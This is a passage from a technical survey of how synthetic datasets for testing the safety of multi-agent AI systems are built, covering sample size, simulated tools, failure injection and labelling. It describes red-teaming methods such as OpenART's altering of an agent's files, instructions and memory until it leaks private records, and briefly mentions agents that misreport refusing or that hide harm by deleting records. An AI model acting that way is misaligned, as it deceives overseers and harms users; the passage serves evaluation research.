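Descriptions of scale can hide this difference. *Matrix* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Meta that runs tens of thousands of agent workflows at once. Each workflow is one task from a list, run through the researcher's design, and the team tested the software on three such designs. AFTraj-2K, a dataset from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), has about 2,300 traces from a set of off-the-shelf frameworks. The researchers made some of its failures by inserting an error into a successful run and continuing from there, so some traces share their opening steps.

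### Deciding when two systems are the same

Two topologies have the same shape, or are isomorphic, if renaming the agents turns one graph into the other. There are therefore far fewer shapes than graphs. The 64 directed graphs for three agents have only 16 shapes, the 4,096 for four agents have 218, and the million or so for five have 9,608.

However, ignoring the agents' roles would count some different systems as the same. A chain from reviewer to triage agent to refund agent has the same shape as the refund team, but the agent with the payment tool acts before any agent has looked up the order. Comparing role names also causes errors, because renaming the reviewer "auditor" would make the same system count as a new one. A sensible compromise is to treat two agents as interchangeable only if they have the same model, tools, memory rule and goal.

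Exact equivalence also misses near-duplicates. Graph edit distance can find them by measuring the smallest number of agents and arrows that a researcher must add, remove or change to turn one graph into the other. Another method is to find the largest part that two graphs share. If that part has k nodes and the graphs have a and b nodes, Kanda and colleagues score their similarity as 2k / (a + b). A six-step plan and a copy without its last step score 2 × 5 / (6 + 5), or about 0.91. The researcher must still choose the score above which two systems count as one.

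Rewording steps can change these measures even when the workflow's structure stays the same. A third of the variants in WorkflowPerturb (14,919) differ from their seeds only in the wording of steps, so their graphs are identical. But the similarity score first matches steps by meaning, and heavily reworded steps may not match. When half the steps were reworded, 59% of the variants scored below 1, and the lowest score was 0.27. A program that used this score to remove near-duplicates would keep many plans whose structure had not changed.

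AgentBreeder's 12-number summaries have a similar weakness because they depend on the name and text of the code. Renaming a system can move its summary away from that of an otherwise identical system, while deleting a line that performs a safety check may barely move it. Running two systems on the same scenarios is slower but more informative. If they succeed and fail on the same scenarios, the second system adds little, even if its code looks very different.

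### Diversity scores

A count of distinct systems treats a collection as equally diverse whether it is balanced or dominated by one type. A diversity score can take the balance into account. One formula comes from the FlowMAS reward, although Wang and colleagues apply it to the outputs of agents within a single workflow. For a collection of K systems, it works like this:

1. Make a table of the similarity between every pair of systems, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and divide every entry by K.
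2. Calculate the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_K, which add up to 1. Each one represents a separate direction in which the systems vary.
3. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ λ log₂ λ, which is high when the eigenvalues are even.
4. Take 2ᴴ as the effective number of systems. Wang and colleagues rescale it to (2ᴴ − 1) / (K − 1), which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a collection has two identical systems and one unrelated system. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the entropy is 0.92. The effective number of systems is 1.89, slightly below 2 because one type appears twice as often as the other.

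The result depends on the similarity measure. If someone reworded one of the twins and the measure lowered their similarity from 1 to 0.8, the effective number would rise to 2.35, even though the systems would behave exactly as before.

### How much information related runs carry

Systems generated from the same template add less statistical information as well as less variety. A *template* here is whatever a group of variants has in common, such as a seed workflow, a benchmark task or a set of rules. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the prompts in safety benchmarks often come from a modest number of templates, so the number of prompts overstates how much information they provide.

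Suppose a collection has n runs, one for each variant, and m variants of each template. Let σ² be the variance of a single run's outcome, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same template. Runs from different templates are independent. The variance of the average outcome is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n².

There are n variances of σ². Each run also has m − 1 relatives, and each of those pairings contributes a covariance of ρσ². The total is therefore

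Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The average of N independent runs would have a variance of σ² / N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the effective sample size:

**n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

ρ is 0 if variants have nothing in common, so every run counts, and 1 if they always give the same result, so each template counts only once. The denominator is called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

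With 100 templates, 100 variants of each and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 10,000 runs therefore give as much information as 10,000 / 30.7, or about 326, independent runs. If a tenth of the runs failed, the correct margin of error would be about 3.3 percentage points, whereas a calculation that ignored the templates would give 0.6.

| Templates | Variants of each | Runs | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 |
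|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,703 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Going from 10 to 100 variants per template requires ten times as many runs but adds only 56 to the effective sample size. Adding new templates increases the effective sample size far more than adding variants, which can never raise it above 100 / 0.3 = 333 independent runs for 100 templates.

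The value of ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between templates, has to come from data. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that when agents repeat the same tasks, ρ rises with the differences in difficulty between tasks and with the agent's consistency on each task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimated ρ at 0.39 or 0.46, depending on the method, for repeated runs of the same agent configuration. Altered variants should usually resemble one another less than exact repeats do, so 0.3 is plausible but will not suit every collection. In the example, the effective sample size would be 917 at ρ = 0.1 and 215 at ρ = 0.46.

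The formula also assumes groups of equal size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average size as a reasonable approximation when they differ, but the approximation is poor if one group dominates. Who&When has 58 failures from Magentic-One and one from each other system, an average of 1.45 per system. At ρ = 0.3, using this average gives an effective sample size of 162, while summing the covariances for the actual group sizes gives only 29. Averaging within each system first, so that Magentic-One counts once, would raise it to about 128, but the result would describe a typical system in the dataset rather than a typical failure.

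Variants are more useful for measuring the effect of a change. If a researcher compares two variants of the same template, whatever they have in common cancels out. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), or 1.4σ² in the example, compared with 2σ² for two unrelated systems. WorkflowPerturb uses its variants this way to measure how damage affects evaluation scores. It still needs many seeds, because the same damage may matter more in one plan than in another.

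### Resampling templates instead of runs

Researchers often calculate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the collection as a stand-in for the wider population and draws new samples from it. For the example, the procedure would be:

1. Draw 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats. Some will appear two or three times, and others not at all.
2. Take all 100 runs of each template drawn, and calculate the failure rate.
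3. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

Drawing 10,000 individual runs instead would give every new sample about 100 runs from each template. The mix of templates would hardly change, so the range would leave out the main source of uncertainty, which is that another researcher would have started from other templates. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for this reason. It builds on Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which showed that treating several answers to one question as independent understates the error.

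Researchers can also resample at both levels, drawing tasks first and then runs within each task. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, used this method to calculate uncertainty after running one agent three times on 26 tasks. An interval based on the reruns alone was narrower because it left out the variation between tasks.

Resampling works poorly when there are few templates. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that, with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. If AgentBreeder's seven original designs were treated as the templates, there would be far fewer than 50 groups. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

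Resampling also cannot reveal anything that all the templates share. If every team runs on the same model, every new sample does too. This matters because the choice of model can affect safety more than the design of the agent. *OpenART* (2026) tested 75 combinations of agent and model, and attributed 73.6% of the variation in attack success to the model and 25.2% to the agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly points out that adding tasks to a leaderboard cannot remove errors that come from the choice of benchmark or scaffold.

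Even a weak influence shared by all the runs greatly reduces the effective sample size. Suppose that sharing a model gives runs from different templates a correlation of just 0.01. Each run in the example has 9,900 runs from other templates to correlate with, which add 9,900 × 0.01 = 99 to the denominator. For conclusions about agents in general, and not just agents built on that model, the 10,000 runs would then be equivalent to about 77 independent runs.

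## Building the tasks, tools and environments

Once researchers have a set of teams, they need tasks and an environment that responds when an agent acts. The environment is often harder to build than the agents. A refund agent is little more than a model with a prompt and some tools, but the shop it works in has orders, stock, a policy, a payment system and customers who write back, and these all have to stay consistent for the whole run.

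### Levels of fidelity

Researchers can build the shop at five levels of fidelity:

| Level | The refund team's shop | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written trace | A model writes the agents' messages and the database's replies, and nothing runs | A few model calls per trace | Events can contradict one another, and the writer decides the ending |
| Imitated tools | The agents run, and another language model answers their tool calls | Extra model calls for every tool call, but no code for each tool | Replies sound right while the stored facts are wrong |
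| Programmed sandbox | A small program stores the orders and moves pretend money | Code and tests for every tool | The program handles only the situations its writer thought of |
| Real software in containers | A real order system runs in isolation with fictional customers | Installation, machine time and a reset after each run | The data, users and outside services are still invented |
| Live services | The agents use a real shop and a real payment system | Accounts, usage limits, fees and possible harm | The service changes between runs, and researchers cannot let the worst failures happen |

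*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers don't use live services for everything. These services need access keys, limit the number of calls and often change without warning. Hand-built sandboxes avoid these problems but cover few domains (eight in one well-known sandbox and five in another). A language model can imitate any tool someone can describe, but it may answer the same call differently each time.

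The level of fidelity can change how safe the same agents appear, so a failure rate means little unless researchers also report that level.

### SynthTools: from a field to a tool to a task

Castellani and colleagues generated imitated tools in bulk, mainly to train agents. A language model worked downwards from broad fields:

1. It divided each field, such as financial trading, into sub-domains, such as options trading strategies.
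2. It proposed tasks for each sub-domain, such as calculating the implied volatility of an option.
3. It wrote the tools for each task, such as a calculator for option prices. Every tool has a description, a list of inputs, error messages and a format for its output.

This process turned 100 fields into 6,800 environments, each with roughly 10 to 14 related tools. A judge examined each tool's replies to eight to ten test calls, and the researchers discarded unreliable tools, reducing the total from 85,447 to 73,883.

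The model then worked in the opposite direction, from tools to tasks. It proposed a chain of tools from one environment and wrote a small task and the correct call for each tool. An agent attempted each small task. If its call was correct and every input came from the task description or an earlier reply, the software updated the environment and moved to the next tool. Otherwise, the model rewrote the small task. Finally, the model merged the small tasks into one request.

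The result was 79,925 tasks, or about 12 per environment. Tasks from the same environment share tools and a subject, so they are related observations. If outcomes within an environment had a correlation of 0.3, the full set would carry as much information as about 18,900 independent tasks.

One task is to refund two items with defective screens. It takes eight calls, which include checking the policy, restocking the items, paying $649.48 and recording the payment in the accounts. The request includes the purchase date, price, tax rate and total. The coffee-grinder failure could not happen here because it depended on a missing date. To study failures of that kind, researchers would have to give the details to one agent and make the others ask for them.

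The collection includes only tasks that an agent had already completed step by step. This suits training, but it leaves out tasks on which agents get stuck. The resulting traces do seem to help with training, since a small model trained on them improved from 43.2% to 53.8% on a test with working real-world interfaces. Measuring safety is more demanding, because one wrong reply from a tool can determine whether a run counts as a failure.

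When an agent calls a SynthTools tool, a program checks the tool's name and the types of the inputs, and a language model checks whether the values make sense. The model then writes a reply based on a record of the environment's current state. If the record shows a full flight, for example, a booking tool should reply that no seats are available.

The simulator's reported 94% accuracy comes from two tests. People checked 200 of its replies by hand and found 94% correct. It also matched ACEBench, a programmed sandbox, on 151 of 161 tool calls. Most of the ten mismatches concerned the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's identity before or after the inputs, and that order would often make no difference to a run.

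### How simulation errors accumulate

If each reply is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that all n replies in a run are correct is pⁿ. At 94% accuracy, this gives:

| Calls in the run | Chance that every reply is correct |
|---|---|
| 8 (the defective-screen refund) | 0.94⁸ ≈ 61% |
| 10 | 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54% |
| 32 | 0.94³² ≈ 14% |

For 90% of 32-call runs to be free of errors, the simulator would need to get 99.7% of calls right. A small uncertainty in per-call accuracy also becomes a large one over long runs. A test of 161 calls cannot rule out a true accuracy of 90% or 97%, at which 3% or 38% of 32-call runs, respectively, would be free of errors.

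Real errors may not be independent. If 6% of tools always reply wrongly and the rest never do, a run that makes all 32 calls to one tool has a 94% chance of being free of errors, while a run that calls eight tools four times each has a 61% chance. Average accuracy is 94% in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict how many long runs will be free of errors. In the ACEBench test, the ten mismatches fell on six of the 20 tools, compared with about eight expected by chance, which is at most weak evidence that errors cluster.

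One error can also cause others. If the simulated payment records lose a refund, later replies that depend on those records may be wrong too. This doesn't change the chance of a run with no errors, but it makes the faulty runs worse. Many other errors do no harm because no agent acts on them. The share of runs with a valid outcome could therefore be well above pⁿ.

Simulator errors can also look like agent failures. Suppose the reviewer releases a payment, but the simulator drops it from the records. The reviewer checks the records, finds no payment and pays again. The trace shows a double payment that accurate records would have prevented.

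### What EnvSimBench measured

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models imitate tools, using 400 tool calls from 167 programmed environments. For each call, a model received the complete stored state and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The correct answers came from running the code.

The seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the state exactly in 99% to 100% of cases where the call changed nothing. Where the call changed something, they succeeded in 10% to 23% of cases, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. In a larger set of cases, the best score fell from 81% for one change to 39% for two and 6% for five. It rose to 24% for seven, probably because some calls make many near-identical changes, such as blocking consecutive dates in a calendar.

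The reply was often plausible when the state was wrong. One model, GLM-5, gave exactly the right reply in 81.7% of the state-changing cases but produced the right state in only 21.3%. In the refund shop, the payment tool could report "refund issued" while the balance stayed the same, and nothing in the reply would show the agent that the refund had failed.

Different models also made the same mistakes. Three rejected valid wildlife sightings because they wrongly considered the latitudes invalid. In another case, four models gave a returned piece of equipment the same plausible but incorrect status. A second model checking the first would therefore miss more errors than if their mistakes were independent.

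These scores are not comparable with the 94% for SynthTools. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if any field differed, including times that the tool reads from a clock while it runs. Such fields appear in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. Castellani and colleagues judged only the reply, and some of their test calls were invalid, so the tool only had to reject them.

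Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the job. It scored 45.3% on the whole benchmark, against 42.3% for the best of the seven, but only 2% on calls with five changes. For now, it is safer to have a program store the balances, dates and permissions, and to use a language model only for free text such as customers' messages.

### OpenART: long tasks in changing environments

OpenART relies more on files and programs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenART Arena*, collected 589,742 tools, written procedures and connectors to outside services from public sources. They chose 50 areas of work, and a language model acting as a planner built scenarios in each:

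1. It starts from a short description of a work situation, such as an operations lead who needs a weekly report on changes to a cloud platform, and picks suitable tools.
2. It writes the goal and lists which files the agent may use and which must stay private.
3. It draws a graph of the steps. Each step's inputs must exist at the start or come from an earlier step, so there is at least one way to finish. The agent may find another.
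4. It creates the files, including decoys and private records that contain identifiable markers.
5. It writes an evaluator, a program that checks whether the agent delivered the report and whether any private markers leaked.

Before accepting a scenario, the software tests the scenario's evaluator on one known safe outcome and one known unsafe outcome. If the evaluator doesn't return 0 for the safe outcome and 1 for the unsafe one, the planner must repair the scenario. In total, 10,513 scenarios passed, and human auditors found 99.3% of the sampled evaluators correct.

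This is a simple way to catch an evaluator that crashes or always gives the same answer. However, an evaluator that searches for exact markers could pass the probes and still miss a private record that an agent paraphrased. Chen and colleagues also required a language-model judge to confirm each success when they calculated attack success rates. That reduces false alarms but does not recover leaks that the evaluator missed.

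A search program then revises the scenarios in rounds. In each round, it changes something the agent can see, such as its files, instructions, tools or memory. The agent attempts the task again, and the program uses the evaluator's score to guide the next change. The goal and the safety rule stay fixed, so a later failure cannot come from a harder task or a stricter rule.

#### Depth and width

Chen and colleagues measured each task's dependency depth, the length of the longest chain of calls in which each needs the result of the one before. They also measured its width, the largest number of calls that do not depend on one another. In the refund shop, an agent can look up the order before or after reading the policy, but must do both before it pays the refund. That task has three calls, a depth of 2 and a width of 2.

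The median OpenART task has 97 calls, a depth of 32 and a width of 12.5. The median task in AgentDojo, an earlier security benchmark, has 2 calls, a depth of 2 and a width of 1. Half of the OpenART tasks have about 90 to 100 calls, which probably reflects the complexity the researchers requested more than the natural variety of office work.

Long tasks reveal failures that short ones would miss. Agents took a median of 37 further actions after first using altered information before they did something unsafe. The benefit of altering the whole environment rather than just the instructions grew with task complexity, from about 2 percentage points in the simplest tasks to about 17 in the most complex.

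#### Model or agent software?

Chen and colleagues tested 15 agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, with five models each. They ran each product as a single agent, so the results do not show how teams behave. The attacks succeeded in 85.0% of cases overall, ranging from 59.2% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The search could take several rounds to find an alteration that worked, so these figures reflect the risk from a persistent attacker rather than the risk in an ordinary run.

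One product, the coding assistant Aider, accounts for most of the 25.2% of variation in success rates attributed earlier to agent software. Attacks on Aider succeeded 59.1% of the time, while averages for the other 14 products ranged from 79.1% to 90.3%. Recalculating from the published rates without Aider lowers agent software's share of the variation to about 7%.

Aider also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, 70.7%, and an agent that doesn't finish a report has fewer chances to leak anything in it. When Chen and colleagues accounted for the model and for task completion, the agent software explained a further 7.6% of the variation. Agent software therefore seems to matter, but probably less than its 25.2% share suggests. The model's 73.6% share depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.8, which alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the five models.

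### Automatic generation and human review

Software can check whether an evaluator can tell two outcomes apart, but it is worse at judging whether a scenario makes sense. ForesightSafety-SAGE and LPS-Bench both use language models to write scenarios but differ in how much people check those scenarios.

For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. A language model used them as examples to write 100 more of each kind. Automatic scoring and rules then selected 60 of each 100, while limiting how many could share a subject or a type of tool. This gave 16 × (7 + 60) = 1,072 scenarios. In one, a summary states that a building has passed all its inspections, but the source records show that a fire-safety reinspection is pending, so the agent should not close the permit.

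Two people later rated the same 160 generated scenarios for realism, tool design and whether the risk label was correct. Of their 320 ratings, 307 (95.9%) were passes. The faults they flagged most often were unclear roles or tasks and wrong risk labels. Less often, they flagged tools that did not suit the task or implausible pressure on the agent.

This audit is weaker evidence than the pass rate suggests. The two raters never rejected the same scenario, since there were 13 failing judgments and they disagreed on 13 scenarios. Each rater spent two hours in total, or about 45 seconds per scenario, which is enough time to notice an odd premise but hardly enough to work out whether the tools would behave sensibly.

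In *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent writes the user's request, another writes the imitation tools, and a third writes the criteria for a safe run. Experts then review every case to check that the tools' logic works and that the criteria capture the intended safety violation, and they remove cases that are too easy. If a case fails, a reviewer sends a short comment back to the agents, which revise the case. The finished benchmark has 570 cases based on 65 scenarios.

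The criteria need this attention because they can determine the result. In one case, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time", but never lists the product leads, and several cards are on file. The criterion requires the agent to notice multiple ambiguities before trying to book. Across 13 models, agents behaved safely in only 7.35% of cases about false assumptions. A more lenient criterion that required only one clarifying question might have produced a higher rate.

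Removing easy cases helps a benchmark separate strong agents from weak ones, but it also raises the failure rate. That rate applies to the cases experts found hard enough to keep, and ordinary requests may be much easier.

Careful review is also hard to scale. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 10,513 OpenART scenarios would need about 1,750 hours, which would cost about $61,000 at the $35 an hour that Jia and colleagues paid. A reasonable compromise is to have software reject broken scenarios and people closely examine a random sample of the rest.

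However, human review does not make a simulated environment realistic. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations cannot fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real deployments. They suggest first adding controlled tool failures, then running selected scenarios in test versions of real applications, and finally in closely monitored real work.

### Scenarios written for several agents

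ForesightSafety-SAGE and LPS-Bench also test single agents. LPS-Bench uses several agents to write its cases, but only one agent attempts each case. To study teams with these collections, researchers would have to divide each task among several agents, as Hagag and colleagues did for ORBIT, and the tasks would still be ones that don't need a team.

*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) describes a way to write scenarios that are designed for groups of agents from the start. The researchers created 100 agents of eight types, such as finance, food and science agents, with 32 tools among them. In each round, the software picks one or more agents at random, and a language model writes a challenging scenario that suits their tools. The agents then cooperate or compete, while another model decides whose turn it is. Judges score every agent, and the model that writes the scenarios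 can use a summary of each agent's weaknesses in later rounds.

Scenarios with several agents exposed unsafe behaviour more often than single-agent scenarios in every setup, across four target models, two scenario writers and three writing strategies. But a scenario counted as unsafe if at least one agent behaved unsafely, so larger groups would be counted as unsafe more often even if the agents had no effect on one another. If each agent has a 20% chance of behaving unsafely, a group of three has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of containing at least one that does. Groups averaged about three agents in a sample that one of the researchers checked by hand, so this effect could be large. A fairer comparison would use the rate of unsafe behaviour per agent, or give one agent the whole group's task.

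Randomly grouped agents also differ from deployed teams, whose members usually have roles chosen for the job. A food agent and a finance agent may have little reason to work together, so the scenario writer may have to invent one.

Searching for failures can also make the scenarios less varied. The researchers measured how much the wording of different scenarios overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Amazon's Nova Lite model wrote the scenarios, the overlap was about 0.6 without feedback from earlier rounds and between 0.72 and 0.85 with it. With DeepSeek R1, the overlap stayed between 0.31 and 0.40, and feedback did not consistently increase it. Switching from Nova Lite to DeepSeek R1 therefore increased variety more than turning off the feedback did.

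## Introducing failures, labelling runs and filtering the results

To study how teams of agents fail, researchers can inject errors into runs or collect failures that occur naturally. Injected failures are labelled from the start, but they may not look like mistakes that agents would make unprompted. Natural failures are real mistakes by the agents, but somebody has to work out afterwards what caused them.

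### Aegis: breaking successful runs

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, built a collection of injected failures by damaging runs that had gone well:

1. They ran six existing multi-agent frameworks on problems in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and everyday research, and kept the runs that reached the right answer. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini with its randomness turned down to zero, so a repeat should go the same way.
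2. For each success, they made several injection plans. A plan lists the agents to disrupt and the errors each should make, from a list of 14 types, such as withholding information from another agent or skipping a check.
3. They ran the task again. When a targeted agent's turn came, another language model either changed what the agent read or replaced its output with a faulty one that suited the task, such as a plausible miscalculation.
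4. If the team now failed, they kept the run and used the plan as its label.

This produced 9,533 traces with 24,843 injected errors, or about 2.6 per trace.

The method's main strength is that every failure has a matching success, in which the same team solved the same problem without the injection, so there is little doubt that the injection caused the failure. It is less clear which of the injected errors, 2.6 on average, was responsible. If a plan deletes the delivery date and also makes the reviewer skip its check, the label attributes the failure to both agents, even if the missing date alone would have caused it.

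Three experts labelled 100 of the traces without seeing the plans. On the usual scale, where 0 is chance, they agreed with one another at 0.85 and with the Aegis labels at 0.81. Language models did far worse. When matching agents to their errors, o3, the best of the models not trained for this task, scored 7.9%. The experts probably had an easier task, since they only had to classify the root cause of each failure, while the models had to list every faulty agent and all its errors.

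Some evidence suggests that the injected errors have a recognisable style. Kong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Aegis, and its score for identifying the faulty agents rose from 36% to 77% on Aegis traces it had not seen. On the natural failures of Who&When, that score rose only from 50% to 51%, although the model's score for identifying the type of error rose from 2% to 10%. Training for more than two passes through the data made the Who&When results worse while the Aegis results kept improving. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers appear to have drawn the test traces at random, so the training and test sets could contain different damaged versions of the same successful run.

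### MAST: failures that nobody planted

The 14 error types in Aegis come from MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 after experts read more than 150 natural failures. MAST groups the errors into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) explains that a judge then extended the labels to more traces. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists 1,242 traces from seven frameworks, in which OpenAI's o1 marked each type of failure as present or absent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a total of 1,642 traces, so more than one version may exist.

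Natural failures still depend on the system that produced them. *MASLab* (2025) examined the research framework AgentVerse running on a small model. On a mathematics benchmark, 57% of AgentVerse's failures were formatting errors that prevented the agents from giving any answer. Stronger models probably make this mistake much less often, so a collection full of such failures provides little evidence about current systems.

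A taxonomy label also doesn't show that the labelled behaviour caused a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate technical faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, "step repetition" appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of careful work.

Rare failures are the hardest to collect this way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 categories, subdivided into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs included all 11 categories but only 81% of the detailed types, and finding 99% of the types took 2,000 runs. With injection, researchers can produce as many examples of a rare type as they like, provided it is on their list. MAST's list came from teams that share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026)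 studied agents that work for different owners and keep private information, and found failures with no counterpart in MAST. If the refund agent had to negotiate with a courier company's agent, Aegis's 14 types would not cover some of the ways the negotiation could fail.

### AFTraj-2K: both kinds in one collection

AFTraj-2K, the dataset for training the AgentForesight detector, has 1,158 safe runs and 1,114 unsafe ones. "Unsafe" means that the team of agents failed its task, whether or not the failure could have harmed anyone. For the injected failures, Zhang and colleagues replaced a random step of a safe run with a faulty one, such as a calculation error or a skipped test. They discarded the new run if the team still reached the right answer.

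Labelling a natural failure required finding the decisive error, which is the earliest step where a correction could have led to success. GPT-5.4 read each failed trace five times and proposed a step each time. It then checked three times whether the error at each proposed step was real, substantial, decisive and the earliest. A step had to meet all four criteria in at least two of the three checks. This is stricter than a simple vote, but GPT-5.4 did all the proposing and checking, so a mistake it makes consistently would pass the checks. The label also depends on GPT-5.4's judgement of what a correction would have achieved, whereas for an injected failure the original run already shows this.

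The mix of injected and natural failures varies by subject. Injection produced all 247 coding failures and 333 of the 397 in mathematics, but 322 of the 470 failures in research and other general tasks were natural. The trained detector's advantage was larger in subjects with a higher share of injected failures. At locating the decisive error, it beat the best untrained model by 30 points in coding and 27 in mathematics, but by only 7 on the general tasks. The detector may have learned to recognise the style of injected errors. But general tasks may also be harder to learn, and the detector did beat untrained models on Who&When, which contains no injected failures.

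### AgentDoG: covering every category

*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a pipeline that plans the whole trace, for a single agent with tools. Before writing anything, it draws three things at random:

- one of 8 sources of risk, such as a corrupted reply from a tool
- one of 14 failure modes, such as acting without confirmation
- one of 10 harms, such as financial loss.

Each draw is independent, so there are 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 possible combinations. The plan also sets whether the agent will notice the danger or fall for it. Language models then write a trace to fit the plan. The collection has more than 100,000 traces, and most categories are well represented.

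Covering failure categories evenly helps a detector learn rare but dangerous failures, but each category's share of the collection then reflects the sampling rule rather than how often it occurs in real use. Suppose 98% of the refund team's real failures are skipped lookups and 2% are corrupted tool replies, while a balanced collection has equal numbers of each. A detector that catches 60% of skipped lookups and every corrupted reply would catch 80% of the failures in the collection, but only 0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 100% = 60.8% of the team's real failures.

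Researchers could correct for this by weighting the categories by their real frequencies, but the records needed to estimate these are mostly private. They would also need to know how often categories occur together, because independent draws make a corrupted payment record as likely to lead to psychological harm as to financial loss. In real use, it probably leads to financial loss far more often.

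### Where the label comes from

When a run is labelled according to the researchers' plan for it, as in Aegis and AgentDoG, the label is correct only if the run followed the plan. AgentDoG's pipeline therefore uses rules and a judge to check that the danger appears where planned and that the agent acts on it in any trace labelled "unsafe".

Checking the environment's final state is a more direct way to label a run than reading the agent's reply, because an agent may say that it refused a request after carrying it out, or that it complied when nothing changed. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program written for each scenario that checks the final state first, such as whether money left the account. If that is inconclusive, the program checks the tool calls. It relies on the agent's reply only when the reply itself is the harm, as when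 an agent reveals a password.

The procedure can still miss violations. A second agent plays the attacker, and the program runs only if the attacker reports success. If the attacker succeeds but reports failure, the run counts as harmless and the measured rate is too low. A check of the final state alone would also miss harm that an agent later covers up, such as when it posts a private record and then deletes it.

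A program can also reliably apply a rule that measures failure poorly. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used a script to label natural runs of a stock-market assistant. The script marked a run as anomalous if there was an error, if the agents left the path an expert expected, or if they used any agent or tool more than once. By this standard, a run in which a refund agent looked up an order twice to be safe would count as a failure. Agreement between two annotators was 0.976, but both used the same script. A standard classifier then reached 98% accuracy, and its most important features included the number of steps and tool calls, so it may have largely relearned the script's rule.

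Researchers leave subtler questions to a judge, but judges often disagree. For ATBench, a test set made with the AgentDoG pipeline, four models from different families labelled 500 traces as safe or unsafe, and all four agreed on only 273. Experts reviewed the other 227. People spot-checked a fifth of the unanimous cases, about 55 traces, and found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 5%. Judges can also disagree about causes, as several models did in *MAESTRO* (2026) when they explained the same failures from identical inputs.

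### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Agreement scores don't show which way a judge tends to err. The o1 judge's agreement with experts on MAST was 0.77, which could mean that it misses failures, invents them or does some of each. To correct a failure rate, researchers need two separate numbers, which they can measure on a set of runs that people have labelled carefully:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true failures that the judge flags.
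- **Specificity** is the share of harmless runs that the judge correctly labels as harmless.

Let p be the true failure rate. The judge flags a share p × sensitivity correctly and a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) by mistake, and the observed rate is the sum of the two. Solving for p gives:

**True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

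Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge flags 12% of the refund team's runs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.91. The true failure rate is then (0.12 + 0.91 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.91 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.81, or about 3.7%. In 1,000 runs, the judge would catch 33 of the 37 failures but also flag 87 of the 963 harmless runs, so nearly three quarters of its 120 flags would be false alarms.

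When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends mostly on specificity. Lowering the sensitivity to 0.80 would raise the estimate only to 4.2%. But a specificity of 0.94 would raise it to 7.1%, and a specificity of 0.88 would reduce it to zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. If the researchers had measured specificity on 100 harmless runs, the true specificity could plausibly be from 0.84 to 0.95. They would need about 800 harmless runs to reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

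Specificity can also be much lower than 0.91, especially if the judge has to assess every step. When Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro this way, it raised a false alarm in 43% of safe runs. Traces in their dataset average 11.5 turns, so a false-alarm rate of about 5% per turn would produce this result if errors were independent.

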